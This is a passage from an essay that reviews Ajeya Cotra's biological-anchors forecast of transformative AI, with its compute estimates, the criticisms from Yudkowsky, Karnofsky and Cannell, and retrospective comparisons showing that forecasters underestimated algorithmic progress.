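Cotra calls the length of an example the effective horizon, meaning how much experience a developer needs to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. For predicting the next word, the effect shows almost immediately, but learning to run a company might take years per example. At 32 seconds per example, her median estimate corresponds to about 3 × 10¹³ examples, and 10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹³ is about 10³¹ FLOP.

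She could not settle on one horizon, so she used three, along with three other ways of relating AI to biology, and gave each a probability:

| Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, about 32 seconds per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Network with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
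| Brain-sized network, about 9 hours per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, about a year per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| All animal brains throughout evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The lifetime estimate starts with the computation a brain does in a billion seconds, or 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, partly because models already needed far more experience than a person. She then reduced the probability of the lowest values, because a company would probably have built such a model already if it took so little compute. This raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

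For evolution, she assumed that the typical ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. If 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time and each performed 10⁴ FLOP/s, then 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution adds up to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

According to Epoch AI's summary, the report estimates affordability by assuming that better methods double the value of each FLOP every two to three years and that the price of a FLOP halves every two and a half years. It also assumes that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP. Together, these assumptions give an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

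### How long does a worse design delay AI?

Cotra's model assumes that the machine is ten times worse designed than the brain, so it does not require a better design. We can change that assumption to see how far the forecast date moves.

A design ten times worse needs ten times as much computation per second. In Cotra's model it also has ten times as many weights, so it needs more examples, and she estimates that training takes about 100 times as much computation in all. Her assumptions about prices, methods and spending after 2025 multiply the computation a developer can in effect afford by about 2.5 per year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about five years. The table also shows the delay at 10.7 times per year, a more recent estimate of the actual growth rate:

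| Design compared with the brain | Training FLOP (9-hour horizon) | Change in date at 2.5 times per year | Change in date at 10.7 times per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 3 × 10³² | 5 years earlier | 2 years earlier |
| 10 times worse | 3 × 10³⁴ | None | None |
| 100 times worse | 3 × 10³⁶ | 5 years later | 2 years later |
| 1,000 times worse | 3 × 10³⁸ | 10 years later | 4 years later |

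The delay would be longer if growth slowed. If spending stopped rising and progress came only from lower prices and better methods, each factor of ten in design would add about eight years to the delay.

The horizon affects the forecast more than the design does. Lengthening it from 32 seconds to a year raises the compute needed for training by seven orders of magnitude, an increase that takes 18 years to achieve at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and we can't estimate it from the brain's computing speed.

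### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that machines and brains use resources too differently for the brain's figures to be much use in forecasting AI. The brain runs on 20 watts, but it would have been silly to predict that AI would match people once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought counting the brain's operations was little better, because a program that works differently from a brain might need vastly more or fewer. He also expected researchers to discover new methods that would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant.

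One reply is that the forecast depends only partly on the brain. Cotra used experiments on neural networks to estimate how much training a network of a given size needs, and she allowed for an error of several orders of magnitude in the figure taken from the brain. Her framework also implied that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which she found roughly consistent with what they could do. This is a weak test, though, because nobody knows how to compare a language model's abilities with a bee's.

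Another reply is that the method can set a limit even if it can't give a date. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's report but still finds it useful for setting a limit. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, helped run Open Philanthropy, so he was defending his own organization's work. He argues that if developers could train a transformative model by brute force by 2050, a cleverer method would only bring the date forward. This holds as long as Cotra's figure is enough computation and nothing else, such as a shortage of suitable data, causes a delay.

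Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with that limit, since he expected AI to arrive sooner. It is a stronger objection to Cotra's use of 2050 as a median. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) recounts his reasoning that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first. According to the retrospective, he was right that the date was too late, but no new paradigm of the sort he expected has appeared. Reasoning models improved the trend from 2024, but they use the same kind of network.

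### Kokotajlo's marker

Kokotajlo makes a narrower claim in his essay on birds and airplanes. He treats a network the size of a brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime, as a useful marker for AI, much as he treats matching the power of bird muscle as a marker for flight. This claim doesn't require him to estimate horizons or add up the computation done by worms.

This much training takes about 10²⁴ FLOP by Cotra's figures, before any adjustment. Google's PaLM model passed that total in 2022, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's figure, and ChatGPT appeared later that year. PaLM reached the total with a much smaller network than the brain and much longer training. It had 540 billion weights, hundreds of times fewer than the brain has synapses, and it trained on 780 billion tokens, around 260 lifetimes of reading by Cotra's conversion.

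The marker also depends on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10²² FLOP, which DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaStar exceeded in 2019. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, which Grok 4 exceeded in 2025. AI became much more useful between 2019 and 2025, so the marker has been a fairly good guide. But this is a single case, and the economic transformation that Kokotajlo has in mind had not happened by the end of 2026.

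### Would progress slow down after matching the brain?

Cannell's prediction that progress will slow once machines match people depends on the brain being near its physical limits. Even if it is, those limits apply to the energy used by each operation, and a better algorithm can do the same task with fewer operations. For example, improved chess programs made a 1994 desktop computer a match for Deep Blue.

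The research organization Forethought models progress from the point when AI can automate AI research, and assumes that algorithms could then still become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching their limits. That would take 6 to 16 years at recent rates, though automated researchers might get there faster. The range is a judgment, since nobody has measured how good the best possible algorithm would be. But if chips can become only ten times as efficient and algorithms can still improve by a factor of a million, the total improvement would be a factor of ten million, almost all of it from algorithmic gains that Cannell's limit doesn't cover.

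Cannell's essay on brain efficiency sets aside the question of whether the brain's learning methods are also close to the best possible, so it wouldn't support him if he replied that they are. The brain's advantage in learning from few words wouldn't support that reply either. It suggests that machines have room to catch up with the brain, but it doesn't show how far anything could surpass it.

Spending could also take machines past human level. At Cannell's figure of one kilowatt per copy, a one-gigawatt data center could run a million copies of a brain-sized model without any gain in efficiency. Companies need years to build data centers and power stations, but they can install a better algorithm on existing machines within days. Better algorithms are therefore a stronger objection than more spending to Cannell's prediction that progress won't be sudden.

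### What happened to Cotra's forecast

Astral Codex Ten describes how John Crox checked such forecasts in 2025 using Epoch AI's data. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing. She had made a smaller error by ignoring that companies could train models for longer. Overall, the computation used for the largest training runs was growing 3.6-fold per year.

Her large mistake was to underestimate progress in algorithms. She expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimated 3.0 times. Over six years, her rate gives about a fivefold gain and Epoch AI's gives a 729-fold gain.

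Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers would find it harder to improve at a broad task than at a standard test. The study's own rate would have given a 23-fold gain over six years, still about 30 times too low. Methods improved faster for the most advanced models than for the old image test, which was an easy target with less left to gain. Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

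We can put the measured rates back into her model. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. Five years of algorithmic progress at a factor of 3.0 made that worth about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with the methods of 2020. If this effective computation keeps growing 10.7-fold per year, the largest training runs reach Cotra's medians much sooner than she expected:

| Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Year reached |
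|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 2024 |
| Brain-sized network, about 32 seconds per example | 10³¹ | 2027 |
| Brain-sized network, about 9 hours per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2030 |
| Brain-sized network, about a year per example | 10³⁸ | 2034 |
| All animal brains throughout evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2037 |

The later dates are doubtful because they depend on enormous training runs. Reaching 3 × 10³⁴ in 2030 would take a run about 800 times as large as Grok 4's, and many of Anthropic's 2026 models used less computation than Grok 4. Still, 2030 agrees with Crox's own result. In 2023, Tom Davidson published an updated version of Cotra's model that also let AI speed up its own development. Its median was 2043, and Crox corrected it to 2030 by using Epoch AI's rates.

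Cotra had revised her own view long before that. In 2022, she moved her median to 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### Other forecasters were too slow as well

The comparison with the brain probably did not cause Cotra's late date, because people who did not use it also underestimated AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events), AI experts, company leaders, the public and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

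In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

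Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd thinks his own prediction of $225 billion in annualized revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in a survey about AI in 2025 were mostly good. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, but the median for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low.

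Todd's examples are not independent, since an acceleration in AI would make many of these forecasts too slow at once. He attributes much of his own error to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Cotra made a similar mistake when she lowered the rate of algorithmic progress in her forecast.

### Skill and luck

Cotra correctly predicted that developers would keep enlarging neural networks and that the networks would keep improving. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were good, and correcting one other rate removes most of the error in her forecast date. The error would be harder to correct if she had misunderstood what drives AI progress.

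Her choice of anchors may have been luckier. Astral Codex Ten points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so using only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would have given almost the same date. It leaves open whether this was due to good design or luck. The date of 2030 doesn't yet confirm that anchor, because transformative AI has not arrived and we don't know how much computation it will take.

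Forecasts also don't need a very accurate estimate of how much the brain computes. If the true figure is 100 times higher or lower than Cotra's, the computation needed for training changes by about four orders of magnitude. That moves the forecast date by ten years if growth is 2.5-fold per year, but by only four years if it is 10.7-fold. The faster developers add computation and improve their methods, the less the exact figure for the brain matters. The growth rate matters more, and forecasters have to get it from the history of AI.

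Moravec forecast the price of processors with skill, but his forecast of AI owed more to luck. Capable systems appeared in the decade he named, but they came from expensive training runs that he had not tried to estimate. If companies had not been willing to spend so much on training, $1,000 processors might have reached his target with no software to make them work like a person.

Cotra could have allowed for being wrong about the rate of algorithmic progress without knowing the true rate. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety organization Apollo Research, criticized her model for using fixed rates for algorithmic progress and chip prices when both were uncertain. If she had included a reasonable chance of much faster algorithmic progress, the model would have assigned a probability above 8% to transformative AI before 2030, even with the same estimate of the brain.
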